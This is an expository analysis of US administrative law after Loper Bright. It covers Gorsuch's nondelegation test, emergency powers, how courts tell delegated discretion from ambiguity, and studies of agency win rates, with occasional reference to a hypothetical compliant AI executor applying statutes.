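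If courts treated a contractor's AI system like this company, an agency could adopt nearly all of the system's recommendations as long as officials kept the final say and the system referred unsettled questions to them. That rule is sensible for an accountant who occasionally meets a gap in the instructions, but it would be much harder to follow for a system administering a whole statute, which would have to refer so many of the important decisions.

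### Gorsuch's alternative

Gorsuch had proposed a stricter general test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and left the Attorney General to specify how it applied to people convicted before it passed. *I'm Leavin' It (All) Up to You*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this an apparently "untrammeled power to determine to whom a federal criminal law will apply". Four justices voted to uphold the law because they read it as implicitly requiring the Attorney General to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible.

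Gorsuch dissented, and Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. He would have judges ask three questions:

1. Did Congress give the executive only the job of finding facts?
2. Did Congress set out which facts to consider and the criteria for measuring them?
3. Did Congress, and not the executive, make the policy judgments?

Gorsuch considers the last question the most important. He would still let officials "fill up the details" of a policy Congress has set. He would also let Congress give the President broad discretion over traditionally executive matters, such as parts of foreign affairs.

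On a strict reading of this test, administrators would work much as Taft's tariff officials did, and a compliant AI executor could carry out most statutes by measuring things and applying a rule. But the test may not be so strict. Legal Planet's *Justice Gorsuch v. the Administrative State* (2019) applied it to the air-quality provision from *Whitman*. Congress limited EPA to a single factor, health, and probably made the policy judgment that health comes before cost. The article argues that the Court probably wouldn't strike the provision down, since Congress could hardly study the technical evidence every few years and set each limit itself. If that is right, EPA would still set the limits under Gorsuch's test.

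In his 2025 dissent, Gorsuch argues for a stricter test. He reasons that the Constitution's framers gave lawmaking to elected representatives so that voters would know whom to blame. In his view, agencies now write most of the rules people live under, often through officials unknown to the public, and the rules change with each new administration. He accepts that courts have reduced the problem by reading statutes for themselves and by requiring clear authorisation for the most important powers, but he thinks neither method helps when Congress explicitly gives its power away.

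He imagined a law letting the Treasury set whatever "just and reasonable" income tax rates would bring the national debt down to a level consistent with "the public interest." The majority could presumably strike this law down because such a large power needs more guidance. But it has never said how much more, and it has upheld other laws that use "just and reasonable" or "the public interest." Gorsuch answers that a phrase may have a settled meaning in one field, such as the rates that monopolies charge, and almost none in another.

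Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, defended the existing test partly on history. Congress has given Presidents discretion since 1789, when it directed that wounded soldiers be paid pensions under whatever regulations the President might make. Gorsuch replied that military pensions had never been a legislative matter. Kavanaugh also thought that the Court's recent decisions on agency power had substantially reduced the danger of broad delegations, so a stricter nondelegation test was less necessary.

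The law professor Richard Epstein (2021) reports that Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law in *Gundy* only so that the Court could settle the issue later with Kavanaugh, who had missed the case. Kavanaugh then wrote that Gorsuch's dissent "may warrant further consideration". But in 2025 he and Roberts joined Kagan's opinion, a setback for Gorsuch, who was left with only Thomas and Alito. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear another nondelegation challenge, this time to how EPA divides production and consumption of certain refrigerant gases among companies (Clark 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The justices gave no reasons, and a refusal to hear a case doesn't decide the legal question, but there is little sign of a majority for a stricter test.

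Support for a nondelegation doctrine extends beyond conservatives. The American Constitution Society's *Toward a Non-Delegation Doctrine That (Even) Progressives Could Like* argues that a broad grant of power is now as likely to produce inaction as useful regulation, and that an administration can also use it to roll back existing rules.

### Emergency powers

Gorsuch has recently been more concerned about powers that Congress gives the President. In a February 2026 tariff case, he warned against the "permanent accretion of power in the hands of one man" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Recipe for a Republic*, 2026). Congress can grant such power by a simple majority, but taking it back is harder because the President can veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers.

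Later that year, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court gave the President control over agencies that Congress had made independent. Gorsuch agreed but observed that the President now also controlled the "enormous legislative and judicial powers" Congress had given these agencies, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Justice Gorsuch charts the path to “return, all the way, to the Constitution”*. Kavanaugh had suggested in 2025 that the Court could either put independent agencies under the President or apply a stricter nondelegation test to them. The Court chose presidential control, which removed one of the more promising reasons for tightening the test.

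In a speech to a judicial conference, reported in September 2026, Gorsuch complained that "everything is an emergency" and that Congress had moved too much power to the executive through emergency legislation and other delegations. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations on emergencies and national security invite abuse but rejects Gorsuch's remedy. Legal Theory Blog's *Huq & Ginsburg on Congressional Power* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by the law professors Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg. They agree with Gorsuch that Congress has become passive, but they trace this to how it organises its work and to electoral incentives, which a court does not change by striking down a vague statute.

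A revived nondelegation doctrine would also be a poor remedy for broad emergency powers, for a reason in Gorsuch's own dissent. He accepts that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs, and he does not object to a 1794 law that let the President impose an embargo, while Congress was in recess, whenever the President thought public safety required it. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), infers that justices who otherwise want a stronger doctrine might uphold broad delegations of this kind. The doctrine could then threaten phone subsidies while leaving many security statutes intact, although it would still apply to emergency powers over purely domestic matters.

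Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the nondelegation test. Courts could decide for themselves what "emergency" or "invasion" means and check whether one exists. Somin notes that the Supreme Court has blocked several uses of emergency power by Presidents Biden and Trump, but always on other grounds. This remedy would make it harder for a President to invoke such a power without cause, but it would do less to guide a President, or a compliant AI executor, in a real emergency, when the statute permits many responses.

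### Constitutional but still open

A statute that passes the intelligible-principle test has a policy and some boundaries that a court can enforce, but officials may still have a wide choice within those boundaries. Even wording in Bull's lowest grade for detail, such as the "public interest", has passed the test since 1943. In *Consumers' Research*, the majority acknowledged that the FCC "exercises significant discretion" and saw nothing unconstitutional in that.

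An agency can narrow its own choices further. Congress let the FCC add principles to those in the statute. The FCC has done so twice, once to require neutrality between competing companies and technologies and once to encourage support for advanced services such as broadband. The Supreme Court described such additions as self-restraint on top of the restraints set by Congress. A compliant AI executor in the FCC's position could use the same power to adopt a principle, such as putting the poorest households first, and then apply it consistently. Its decisions would be more predictable, but the executor, not Congress, would have chosen the principle.

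## Who decides what an unclear statute means since Chevron ended?

A statute can pass the intelligible-principle test and still contain words that careful readers understand differently. From 1984 to 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reading of such words if it was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have decided the meaning themselves. But the Supreme Court also said that Congress gives the choice to the agency in some statutes, and lower courts disagree about how to recognise them.

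### Chevron's two steps

The old rule, Chevron deference, takes its name from the 1984 case about the term "stationary source", *Chevron U.S.A., Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* It typically applied when Congress had given an agency general power to make rules with the force of law. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, a judge then took two steps:

1. The judge used the ordinary methods of interpretation to see whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer was final.
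2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

At the second step, judges treated an ambiguity as an implied delegation, presuming that Congress had left the words unclear so that the agency could settle them. The rule's defenders added that agencies know their subjects better than judges do and are politically accountable. In the 1984 case, Congress had not specified whether a "source" was a whole plant or a single machine, so the Supreme Court let EPA choose the whole plant.

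Under Chevron, an agency could switch between reasonable readings of an ambiguous statute. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that an agency could even replace a court's earlier reading, unless the court had found the statute unambiguous. Few legal rules came up as often as Chevron, which courts cited more than 18,000 times in forty years, or about 450 times a year, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). The Supreme Court stopped deferring under Chevron after 2016, but lower courts had to keep applying it.

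### What changed in 2024

*Loper Bright* and its companion case, *Relentless*, began when herring fishermen objected to paying for monitors the government required on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in deciding their cases. It relied only on section 706 of the APA, under which courts decide questions of law, and did not rule on the fishermen's constitutional arguments.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a presumption about what Congress intended is justified only if it is roughly true, and that ambiguity is poor evidence that Congress meant to give the agency a choice. Judges also routinely have to decide what unclear statutes mean in cases that involve no agency, and Roberts saw no reason for them to stop short of an answer because an agency has offered its own. A judge must therefore keep interpreting the statute until one reading seems best.

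The agency's view can still influence the judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), that view has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control", and judges give it more weight when the agency has considered the question thoroughly, reasoned soundly and kept the same position over time. Lawyers call this Skidmore respect. The *Loper Bright* majority thought respect especially appropriate for a reading that dates from around the time Congress passed the law.

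The long dispute over internet regulation shows the difference this makes. The FCC has gone back and forth on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which it can regulate much like a telephone line, or an "information service", over which it has far less power. While Chevron lasted, judges accepted both answers. They upheld rules based on the first, and Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) summarises a later ruling that left in place the FCC's choice of the second, which the agency had made in favour of a "light-touch" policy. But in 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the statute for itself. It held that broadband providers offer only an information service and struck down the FCC's latest rules. To restore them, a future FCC would need a new statute or a court that disagrees with the Sixth Circuit, because a better explanation from the agency would not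 be enough.

The majority protected older rulings. If a court upheld an agency's action under Chevron, that decision remains a precedent, and a challenger can't overturn it merely because the judges relied on Chevron.

*Loper Bright* formally binds only the courts, but the Congressional Research Service expects agencies to adapt by interpreting statutes more as judges do. A compliant AI executor would have to do the same. Under *Chevron*, it could have adopted any reasonable reading its superiors preferred. Now it would have to look for the reading a court would find best, which for a difficult text means predicting how judges will reason.

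### The discretion that survives

In a short passage, the majority accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that the agency is "authorized to exercise a degree of discretion". It described three kinds of statute that do this:

- Congress lets the agency define a term. In a federal wage law, for example, it exempted workers who provide "companionship services" to people too old or infirm to look after themselves, and left the Labor Secretary to issue regulations in which these terms are "defined and delimited".
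- Congress lets the agency make rules to "fill up the details" of a scheme. The majority took this phrase from an 1825 case and gave no modern example.
- Congress sets limits with a flexible word, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under the Clean Air Act, EPA regulates power plants' hazardous pollution if its Administrator "finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary".

When a statute delegates discretion to an agency, the judge checks that the delegation is constitutional, determines its boundaries, and makes sure that the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within them. This last check is arbitrary-or-capricious review, which doesn't require the agency to have made the best choice.

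A court can still decide a case by setting the limits of an agency's discretion. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, rejected a tax rule about income that foreign law prevents a company from receiving. The tax authorities had first defended the rule as a reasonable reading of a silent statute. After *Loper Bright*, they argued that the statute gave them discretion. The judges found a better reading of the statute than the agency's, and added that even if the statute did delegate discretion, they would still have to set the limits of that discretion from its text.

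To see how often Congress writes provisions of these three kinds, researchers at Harvard Law School went through nine major environmental and natural-resources statutes, including the Clean Air Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Mining Act of 1872. They recorded more than 1,500 provisions that delegate authority to a federal agency. For each one they noted what Congress told the agency to do, which factors it had to consider, and whether the question was one of law, policy, fact or a mixture. They then looked for the Supreme Court's three kinds of discretion:

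| Kind of discretion | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a term | Provisions that let an agency give a term its meaning | Nearly 40 |
| Filling up the details | Provisions on establishing or managing a plan or programme | About 120 |
| Filling up the details | Provisions on setting or approving standards | More than 210 |
| Flexible words | Uses of "reasonable" about agency decisions | About 100 |
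| Flexible words | Uses of "appropriate" about agency decisions | About 130 |

The last two rows count words, so one provision may appear in both or also in a higher row. Even with no overlap, the total would be about 600, or two-fifths of the provisions. The researchers describe their filter as conservative and think other phrases, such as "in the judgment of" the Administrator, also show delegated discretion.

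The middle rows are the least certain. The researchers had to decide what "filling up the details" covers because the Supreme Court gave no example of it. An order to set a standard may also leave little to decide. For example, EPA's limits for existing waste incinerators must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. The researchers read only the statutes and not the cases interpreting them, so the Harvard database is best read as a list of places where an agency could argue it has discretion. Whether judges will agree depends on the test they use.

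### How judges tell delegation from ambiguity

The Sixth Circuit adopted a demanding test in *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024). A Mexican citizen living unlawfully in the United States had asked the government to cancel his deportation. The law allows this if, among other things, deportation would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to certain relatives. The Board of Immigration Appeals found that he had not shown such hardship, and the government asked the court to defer to the Board.

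The court refused. As Wiley Rein's *6th Circ. Ruling Paves Path Out Of Loper Bright 'Twilight Zone'* (2025) explains, the court will find delegated discretion only if a statute contains both broad language, such as "reasonable" or the hardship phrase, and wording that expressly lets the agency exercise judgment about that language, such as "if the Administrator finds". The hardship provision had only the broad language. Judge Amul Thapar, who wrote the opinion, argued that if broad words alone were enough, courts would be restoring Chevron without admitting it. He pointed out that the statutes cited in *Loper Bright* contained both elements.

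This test is fairly easy to apply, but the result then depends heavily on whether the statute's drafter happened to write "finds". The test is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the Utah railway. Stephenson (2026) notes in *The Gray Area* that the justices in that case treated "significant" and "feasible" as words that imply a delegation. Wiley Rein adds that the Sixth Circuit left unclear how broad the language must be and whether a general power to make rules could supply the second element. The parties had not briefed the issue.

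In April 2026 the same court considered an easier statute, the "companionship services" exemption. Americare, an Ohio company, employs home carers, nearly all of whom look after their own relatives. The Labor Department sued the company for unpaid overtime. In 1975 the Department had allowed agencies like Americare to use two exemptions from overtime pay, one for companions and one for live-in domestic workers. In 2013 it restricted both exemptions to the household receiving the care. Americare argued that the 2013 rule was unlawful.

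Judge Stranch (2026), writing for the court in *United States Department of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services, Inc.*, upheld the Department's rule. Congress had told the Department to "define" the terms, or state precisely what they mean, and to "delimit" them, or fix their boundaries. The Supreme Court had held in 2007 that whether to cover outside employers was one of the details Congress had left to the Department. The Department had also explained its reversal by noting that most people who needed such care in the 1970s went into nursing homes, but home care had since become a large industry with increasingly skilled workers.

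Stranch observed that an agency without delegated authority may no longer be free to change course in this way, because the statute's single best meaning binds it even when circumstances change. In both Americare's case and the broadband case, an agency reversed its policy under an unchanged statute. The main difference is that the Labor Department could do so because Congress had authorized it to define the term, while the FCC could not because the Sixth Circuit had found that the statute had a single best meaning.

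All three judges ruled for the Department, but they disagreed about the extent of its power. Congress had put the words "defined and delimited" in the companionship exemption but not in the one for live-in workers. Two judges extended the power to live-in workers who are also companions, but Judge John Bush saw no basis for that in the text. He would have applied the Department's definition of "domestic service" wherever the term appears. Without the 2007 precedent, he would have ruled against the Department, because Congress had let it delimit only certain terms, none of which concerns who the employer is. So even when Congress delegates in plain words, judges can disagree about how far the delegation goes.

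A case about phone tracking shows how judges can divide a dispute between themselves and the agency. Verizon had sold access to its customers' locations. One company with access let law enforcement officers locate people, and a Missouri sheriff did so by uploading irrelevant papers, including a health insurance policy, in place of warrants. The FCC fined Verizon $46.9 million for failing to protect the data. Federal law protects information relating to the "location" of a telecommunications service, and Verizon argued that this covered only where a customer was during a call.

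Judge Nathan (2025), in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, interpreted the statutory definition for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, without deferring to the FCC. She analysed the definition's grammar and reasoned that a phone's location relates to the service even when nobody is talking, because the phone has to stay in contact with nearby towers to receive calls. The FCC won this point because the court agreed with its reading. The court was more lenient in reviewing the finding that Verizon's safeguards were inadequate, asking only whether the FCC had been reasonable. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Second Circuit Upholds FCC Forfeiture After Identifying Delegation of Discretionary Authority* (2025) presents the case as an example of a court independently reviewing a statute and finding that it delegates discretion to the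 agency.

Other courts have found discretion in much less explicit wording. Congress entitles some federal employees to overtime pay for work that is "officially ordered or approved". In 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears such pay claims, upheld a regulation requiring the approval to be in writing. The majority thought the statute required some formality but did not specify it, so the agency could. Four judges dissented because they saw no delegation, and they noted that Congress had expressly required writing elsewhere in the same statute.

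### Two proposals for drawing the line

Hickman and Wildermuth propose a more systematic method in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*. Judges would start with the words that give the agency its power to make rules, and only then turn to the unclear term. In a specific delegation, Congress tells the agency to elaborate a particular term or requirement, as in the companionship exemption. In a general or "housekeeping" delegation, Congress lets the agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out the statute. Hybrid delegations fall between these.

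Judges would review rules made under specific and hybrid delegations only for reasoned decisionmaking. If a rule rested on a housekeeping power, they would interpret the statute themselves, perhaps giving the agency's view some respect under Skidmore.

Bush drew on this scheme in Americare's case and went further. The wage law also lets the Labor Department make "necessary" rules, but in his view a general power like that covers only procedural rules, interpretations and statements of policy, not rules that bind the public. He thinks lawyers generally understood this limit in the early years of the APA and that the Supreme Court later stopped enforcing it. If other judges agreed, courts could strike down binding rules that any agency made under a general power.

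Hickman and Wildermuth's method lets judges point to specific words in the statute instead of deciding how vague is vague enough. But it doesn't fit the Supreme Court's third category very well, because a flexible word like "reasonable" may appear in a statute that grants only general rulemaking power. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that often sues agencies, accepts in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that an agency may have discretion in that situation.

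Stephenson's test depends on the type of question. It revives the Gray doctrine, named after *Gray v. Powell* (1941), in which the Supreme Court let an agency decide whether a railway that burned coal from mines it had contracts with was a coal "producer". The 1944 newsboys case took the same approach. An agency that issues permits or imposes penalties often has to decide which cases fall within a category that Congress described imprecisely. Stephenson would presume that Congress left those decisions to the agency, within reason. Judges would still decide questions that they can answer by analysing the statute's text or structure, however hard those are, and many of these are choices between distinct alternatives.

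This distinction gives sensible results in the earlier examples. Whether a "stationary source" is a whole plant or each machine in it looks like a choice between distinct alternatives, so a judge would decide. How much a group of squirrels must differ from others to count as "distinct" requires drawing a line, so the wildlife agency would decide. Stephenson adds two limits. An agency would normally get no deference for a view it had announced informally, without a procedure such as notice and comment. It would also get none if the line was so important that Congress must have had a specific intention about it.

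It is unclear whether *Loper Bright* permits this. On the Notice & Comment blog, Stephenson argues that section 706 restated how courts were already reviewing agencies in 1946, and that courts kept applying a version of the Gray doctrine for decades. But the Supreme Court described this kind of deference as inconsistent and "cabined to factbound determinations". The railway and newsboys cases fit that description. A regulation that draws one line for a whole industry is harder to describe as factbound, and Stephenson's proposal covers such regulations too.

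In *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026), Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer for the *Loper Bright* fishermen, objects to implied delegation altogether. He wants judges to defer only where Congress has expressly given the agency discretion, and he endorses Thapar's test. Yet he also argues that words like "reasonable" are themselves express delegations, because their best meaning is that the agency may choose. These views are hard to reconcile, since Thapar requires more than a broad word. If "reasonable" is enough, Mulvey and Stephenson may disagree more about whether to call the delegation express or implied than about what agencies can do. They would still disagree about imprecise nouns such as "producer".

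The asylum case *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* raised the question of who decides whether undisputed facts amount to "persecution". The Supreme Court avoided giving a general answer by finding that Congress had separately told courts to review orders in such cases deferentially.

### Chevron under another name?

Many opponents of Chevron worry about the discretion agencies still have. Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on 'Loper Bright'*, report that critics expect this exception to displace the rule that judges decide what statutes mean. Once a judge finds a delegation, the remaining check on the agency's reasoning is very close to Chevron's second step. Stranch called the two standards substantively similar, "if not identical". If judges readily found delegations in unclear words, agencies would recover most of the discretion they lost when Chevron ended.

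The Chamber's brief gives two examples that support the worry. One is *Relentless*, which went back to a trial court after the Supreme Court's decision. In 2025 that court ruled for the government again, this time because a general rulemaking power gave the government enough discretion to make the fishermen pay. Congress had expressly authorised such charges for certain other vessels but not for these, so the court read "details" generously. The fishermen have appealed.

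The Chamber's other example comes from another phone-tracking case, against Sprint and T-Mobile. Congress capped the penalty for a "continuing violation" at $1 million for any single act or failure to act. The FCC counted each company's delay in ending its data-sharing programme as dozens of violations, one for each business that still had access, and the fines came to more than $90 million. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. treated the counting as a matter of FCC discretion. The Chamber, which in July 2026 asked the Supreme Court to take the case, calls it a question of law. The Chamber has an interest in lower fines, but its argument is good. Even Stephenson would probably let judges decide whether one delay is one violation or dozens.

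Some scholars had predicted that little would change. In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, Desai reads the decision mainly as a statement of the principle that courts have the last word on the law. He thinks judges can consider the same factors as before, within a tidier structure, and that agencies still know more about their subjects than courts do.

That underrates how much harder it now is for an agency to change its reading of a statute. Under *Chevron*, an agency could reinterpret an ambiguous term and expect judges to accept the new reading. Now, if a court decides that a term has one meaning, the agency must follow it, as the FCC has found with broadband. The critics' fear is better founded where Congress used a word like "appropriate". But agencies were always making policy when they applied such words, and *Loper Bright* was not meant to give that job to judges.

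### One phrase under both rules

Most statutes raise questions of both kinds. In the Grand Canyon law, which is also one of Stephenson's illustrations, Congress required "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Suppose that the agencies wrote a plan and an air-tour company sued:

| Question | Under Chevron | Since *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| Does "natural quiet" mean freedom from aircraft noise only, or from all human noise? | The agencies, if the text was unclear and their reading reasonable | The court |
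| How much of the park must be quiet, and for how many hours a day? | The agencies, within reason | Disputed, but probably the agencies |
| Which routes should lose flights? | The agencies | The agencies |

Judges now decide the first question, which is a choice between two distinct readings. A court can compare them using the rest of the statute and what Congress knew about the canyon. The third question is not about what the phrase means, so the end of Chevron does not affect it.

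The second depends on the test. Under the Gray doctrine it is line-drawing, so the agencies would decide. Under the Sixth Circuit's test they would get no deference unless Congress had also written something like "as the Secretary determines". Without such language, a judge would have to decide independently what counts as "substantial". But interpreting the word will not produce a percentage of the park or a number of hours. The judge could rule that quiet in a tenth of the park is too little, but would have no legal reason to prefer half the park to three-fifths.

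So the agencies would still have to pick the figure, even under the strictest test. A later administration could change it from half to three-fifths if it gave good reasons. But if the court had held that "natural quiet" concerns only aircraft, no administration could use the phrase to restrict noisy buses.

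## Have agencies lost room in practice since 2024?

It is hard to tell how much freedom agencies have lost because Chevron ended. Most of the evidence is win rates, the share of cases in which judges accept an agency's reading of its statute. Researchers disagree about whether win rates have fallen, and even a reliable win rate is only a rough measure of an agency's freedom.

### The record under Chevron

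*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) is the usual baseline. It covers 1,558 agency readings of statutes in published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited Chevron. The courts upheld 71 percent of the readings. They applied Chevron to about three-quarters of them, and agencies won 77.4 percent of those, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. When courts gave no deference, agencies won 38.5 percent of the time.

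This advantage came from Chevron's second step, where a court that had found the statute unclear asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable. Agencies won 93.8 percent of the cases that reached that step. In the 30 percent of Chevron cases where the court found the statute clear, agencies won only 39 percent of the time.

Chevron may not have caused the gap of nearly 24 points, because judges had some choice about when to apply it. In an extreme example from Stiglitz (2026), *Deference Realities*, judges cite Chevron only when they already agree with the agency, so agencies win every Chevron case even though the rule changes nothing. The Sixth Circuit's record looks a little like this. It applied Chevron to only 61 percent of the agency readings it reviewed, but when it did, agencies won 88 percent of the time, the highest rate of any circuit. Barnett and Walker warn that they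 can't tell from their figures what caused the gap. If Chevron did cause it, agencies should have lost many more cases after Chevron ended.

### The first fourteen months

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 cases from roughly the first fourteen months after *Loper Bright*. They count a case as a win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for some other reason. Agencies won 52 of the cases, or 57 percent:

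| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron settled the question | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute was unclear, and its best reading gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The statute was unclear, and the court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |

Judges who find that Congress gave an agency discretion still nearly always uphold what the agency did, much as they did at Chevron's second step. But they found such discretion in only a fifth of these cases, while about half of all the agency interpretations in Barnett and Walker's sample reached the second step. This difference is the best sign in the data that agencies have lost room.

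But the two samples aren't strictly comparable. Barnett and Walker left out trial courts, and Goodwin and Holm don't explain how they found their cases. Even if the 91 cases were a random sample, chance alone could put the true win rate between about 47 and 67 percent. The categories may also partly reflect the results, since a judge who is going to reject an agency's reading has good reason to call the statute clear. Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that key terms are ambiguous, but this may help them less than the table suggests.

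Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong regulation. In the center's companion post, *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, Goodwin calls the decision "anti-democratic" because judges, unlike the head of the executive branch, never answer to voters. Ryan Mulvey, the fishermen's lawyer, replied in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomed the end of Chevron. Mulvey doesn't dispute the 57 percent. He thinks Chevron encouraged agencies to exceed their powers and that judges are now doing their job by stopping them. In his view, the agencies' poor record on clear statutes proves this.

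That record is weak evidence, because Chevron never protected a reading that contradicted a clear statute, and agencies lost most of those cases before 2024 too. Mulvey could reply that Chevron had encouraged them to try such readings. But counting cases can't show whether judges are correcting agencies or overruling them for no good reason, because that depends on who read each statute correctly.

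### How large was the fall?

Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax litigator, told a conference in January 2026 that agencies' win rates had held steady at around 60 percent, according to Shaw (2026), in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg ‘Tsunami’*. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports the department as saying that appellate courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department has some interest in this account because it defends agencies in court. But its figure is only three points above Goodwin and Holm's, and the main disagreement is about how often agencies used to win.

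Stiglitz's research supports the department. Stiglitz used language models to search about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, from 1875 to 2020, and found about 28,000 that reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Law students coded a sample by hand to train a model that identified whether the agency had won. In tests, the model's results matched the students' coding 84 percent of the time.

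In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60 percent of cases both before 1937, when judges mostly decided legal questions for themselves, and under Chevron. Stiglitz also compared the five years before the 1984 decision with the five years after it, adjusting for the judges and agencies involved, and estimated that Chevron raised the win rate by less than half a percentage point.

Stiglitz suggests that judges usually accept the position of an agency that has a detailed record and competent lawyers, because judges are generalists with little time and few staff. When they care enough about a case to rule against the agency, they can do so under almost any doctrine. Under Chevron, for example, they could call the statute clear.

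Stiglitz's data stop four years before *Loper Bright*, so they can't show its effect. But a 57 percent win rate, which looks like a sharp drop from Barnett and Walker's 71 percent, would be ordinary in that series. Stiglitz expects that agencies may lose more often from now on, though probably for reasons other than the change in doctrine.

Agencies were already losing more often on their largest rules while Chevron was still the law. *Major Rules in the Courts*, a study introduced on the Notice & Comment blog, tracked all of the roughly 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Courts upheld 63 percent of the challenged rules from the Clinton administration but only 32 percent of those from the first Trump administration.

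### How often agencies changed their readings

Justice Gorsuch argued that agencies switched their readings of statutes so often under Chevron that people suffered "regulatory whiplash". Bressman and Stack (2025) tested this claim in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*. They found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a regulation's reading of a statute at Chevron's second step. Each decision meant that the statute was ambiguous and that the agency could lawfully adopt a different reading. Bressman and Stack traced what the agencies did next.

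Agencies amended most of the regulations, often several times, but reversed the reading that the court had upheld in only three:

- The Federal Communications Commission changed its classification of broadband.
- The Labor Department changed its mind about whether certain union bodies made up only of public-sector locals must file financial reports.
- The Education Department repealed, and later restored, limits on student debt for courses that must prepare students for "gainful employment".

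If agencies rarely used this freedom to reverse their readings of statutes, they lost less in 2024 than people arguing over *Chevron* suggested. But Bressman and Stack count a reversal only when the new reading is wholly inconsistent with the old one. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service removed the gray wolf from the endangered species list in some states, then across most of the country, and later put it back in most states after a court order. These changes don't count as reversals because the service kept its view that it could remove a species in only part of its range. It was applying the same reading to new facts and policies, which agencies can still do after *Loper Bright*.

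The study also leaves out regulations that no court had reviewed and interpretations that agencies adopted while deciding individual cases. Reversals may be more common among these. Between 2016 and 2024, for instance, the federal health department interpreted the ban on sex discrimination in the 2010 Affordable Care Act to cover gender identity, withdrew that protection, and then restored it.

### One field in detail: health care

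*Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* (Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen, 2026) examines court opinions and filings for signs that *Loper Bright* had upset health regulation, which is full of technical terms, as many commentators expected. Lawyers and judges cited the decision more than 4,000 times in its first year, but only a few hundred of those citations were in cases involving a federal health agency. Most courts that cited it did so in passing or found that it made no difference.

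Courts have mostly stood by rulings made before *Loper Bright*. One long dispute concerns Title X, the law under which the federal government funds family-planning clinics. Different administrations have forbidden, allowed or required these clinics to refer patients for abortions. In 1991 the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and upheld a ban. Tennessee recently challenged a 2021 rule that required referrals on request. The Sixth Circuit held that its earlier decision on a Title X rule was binding, and added that the statute's best reading permitted referrals. Courts have therefore accepted opposite policies under the same statutory text, one before *Loper Bright* and one after it.

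A new rule did less well in court. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to regulate tests that a single laboratory develops and uses itself, classing them as medical "devices", after faulty results had led patients to receive unnecessary care or go without care they needed. The FDA argued in the rule that its reading of the statute was the best one, but a district judge struck the rule down in 2025, holding that the statute's plain language ruled it out. Gluck and her colleagues think a court might well have upheld the rule under Chevron, because the statutory definition of a device is broad.

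The Trump administration didn't appeal. It also dropped an appeal over the latest version of the sex discrimination rule, after promising the states that had sued that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Because the government stopped defending the agency's reading, we can't learn from either case whether an appeals court would have accepted it.

### Why win rates are a poor measure of discretion

Agencies change what they attempt when the law changes. Stiglitz uses a simple model to show how this affects win rates. An agency chooses how bold a reading to adopt, from 0 (the most cautious) to 1 (the boldest), before it knows which judge will hear the case. Each judge rejects readings beyond a personal limit, and deference raises every judge's limit by the same amount, δ. The agency likes bold readings but gains nothing if it loses. If the judges' own limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agency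 chooses the boldness x that maximises

x × (1 − x + δ)

where the part in brackets is its chance of winning. The best choice is x = (1 + δ)/2.

Suppose δ is 0.2. The agency chooses a boldness of 0.6 and wins 60 percent of its cases. If the Supreme Court then abolishes deference, the agency wins only 40 percent of cases over the rules it has already written. Once it adjusts, it chooses a boldness of 0.5 and wins 50 percent. Its win rate has regained half of what it lost, but it still reads statutes more cautiously than it did under deference.

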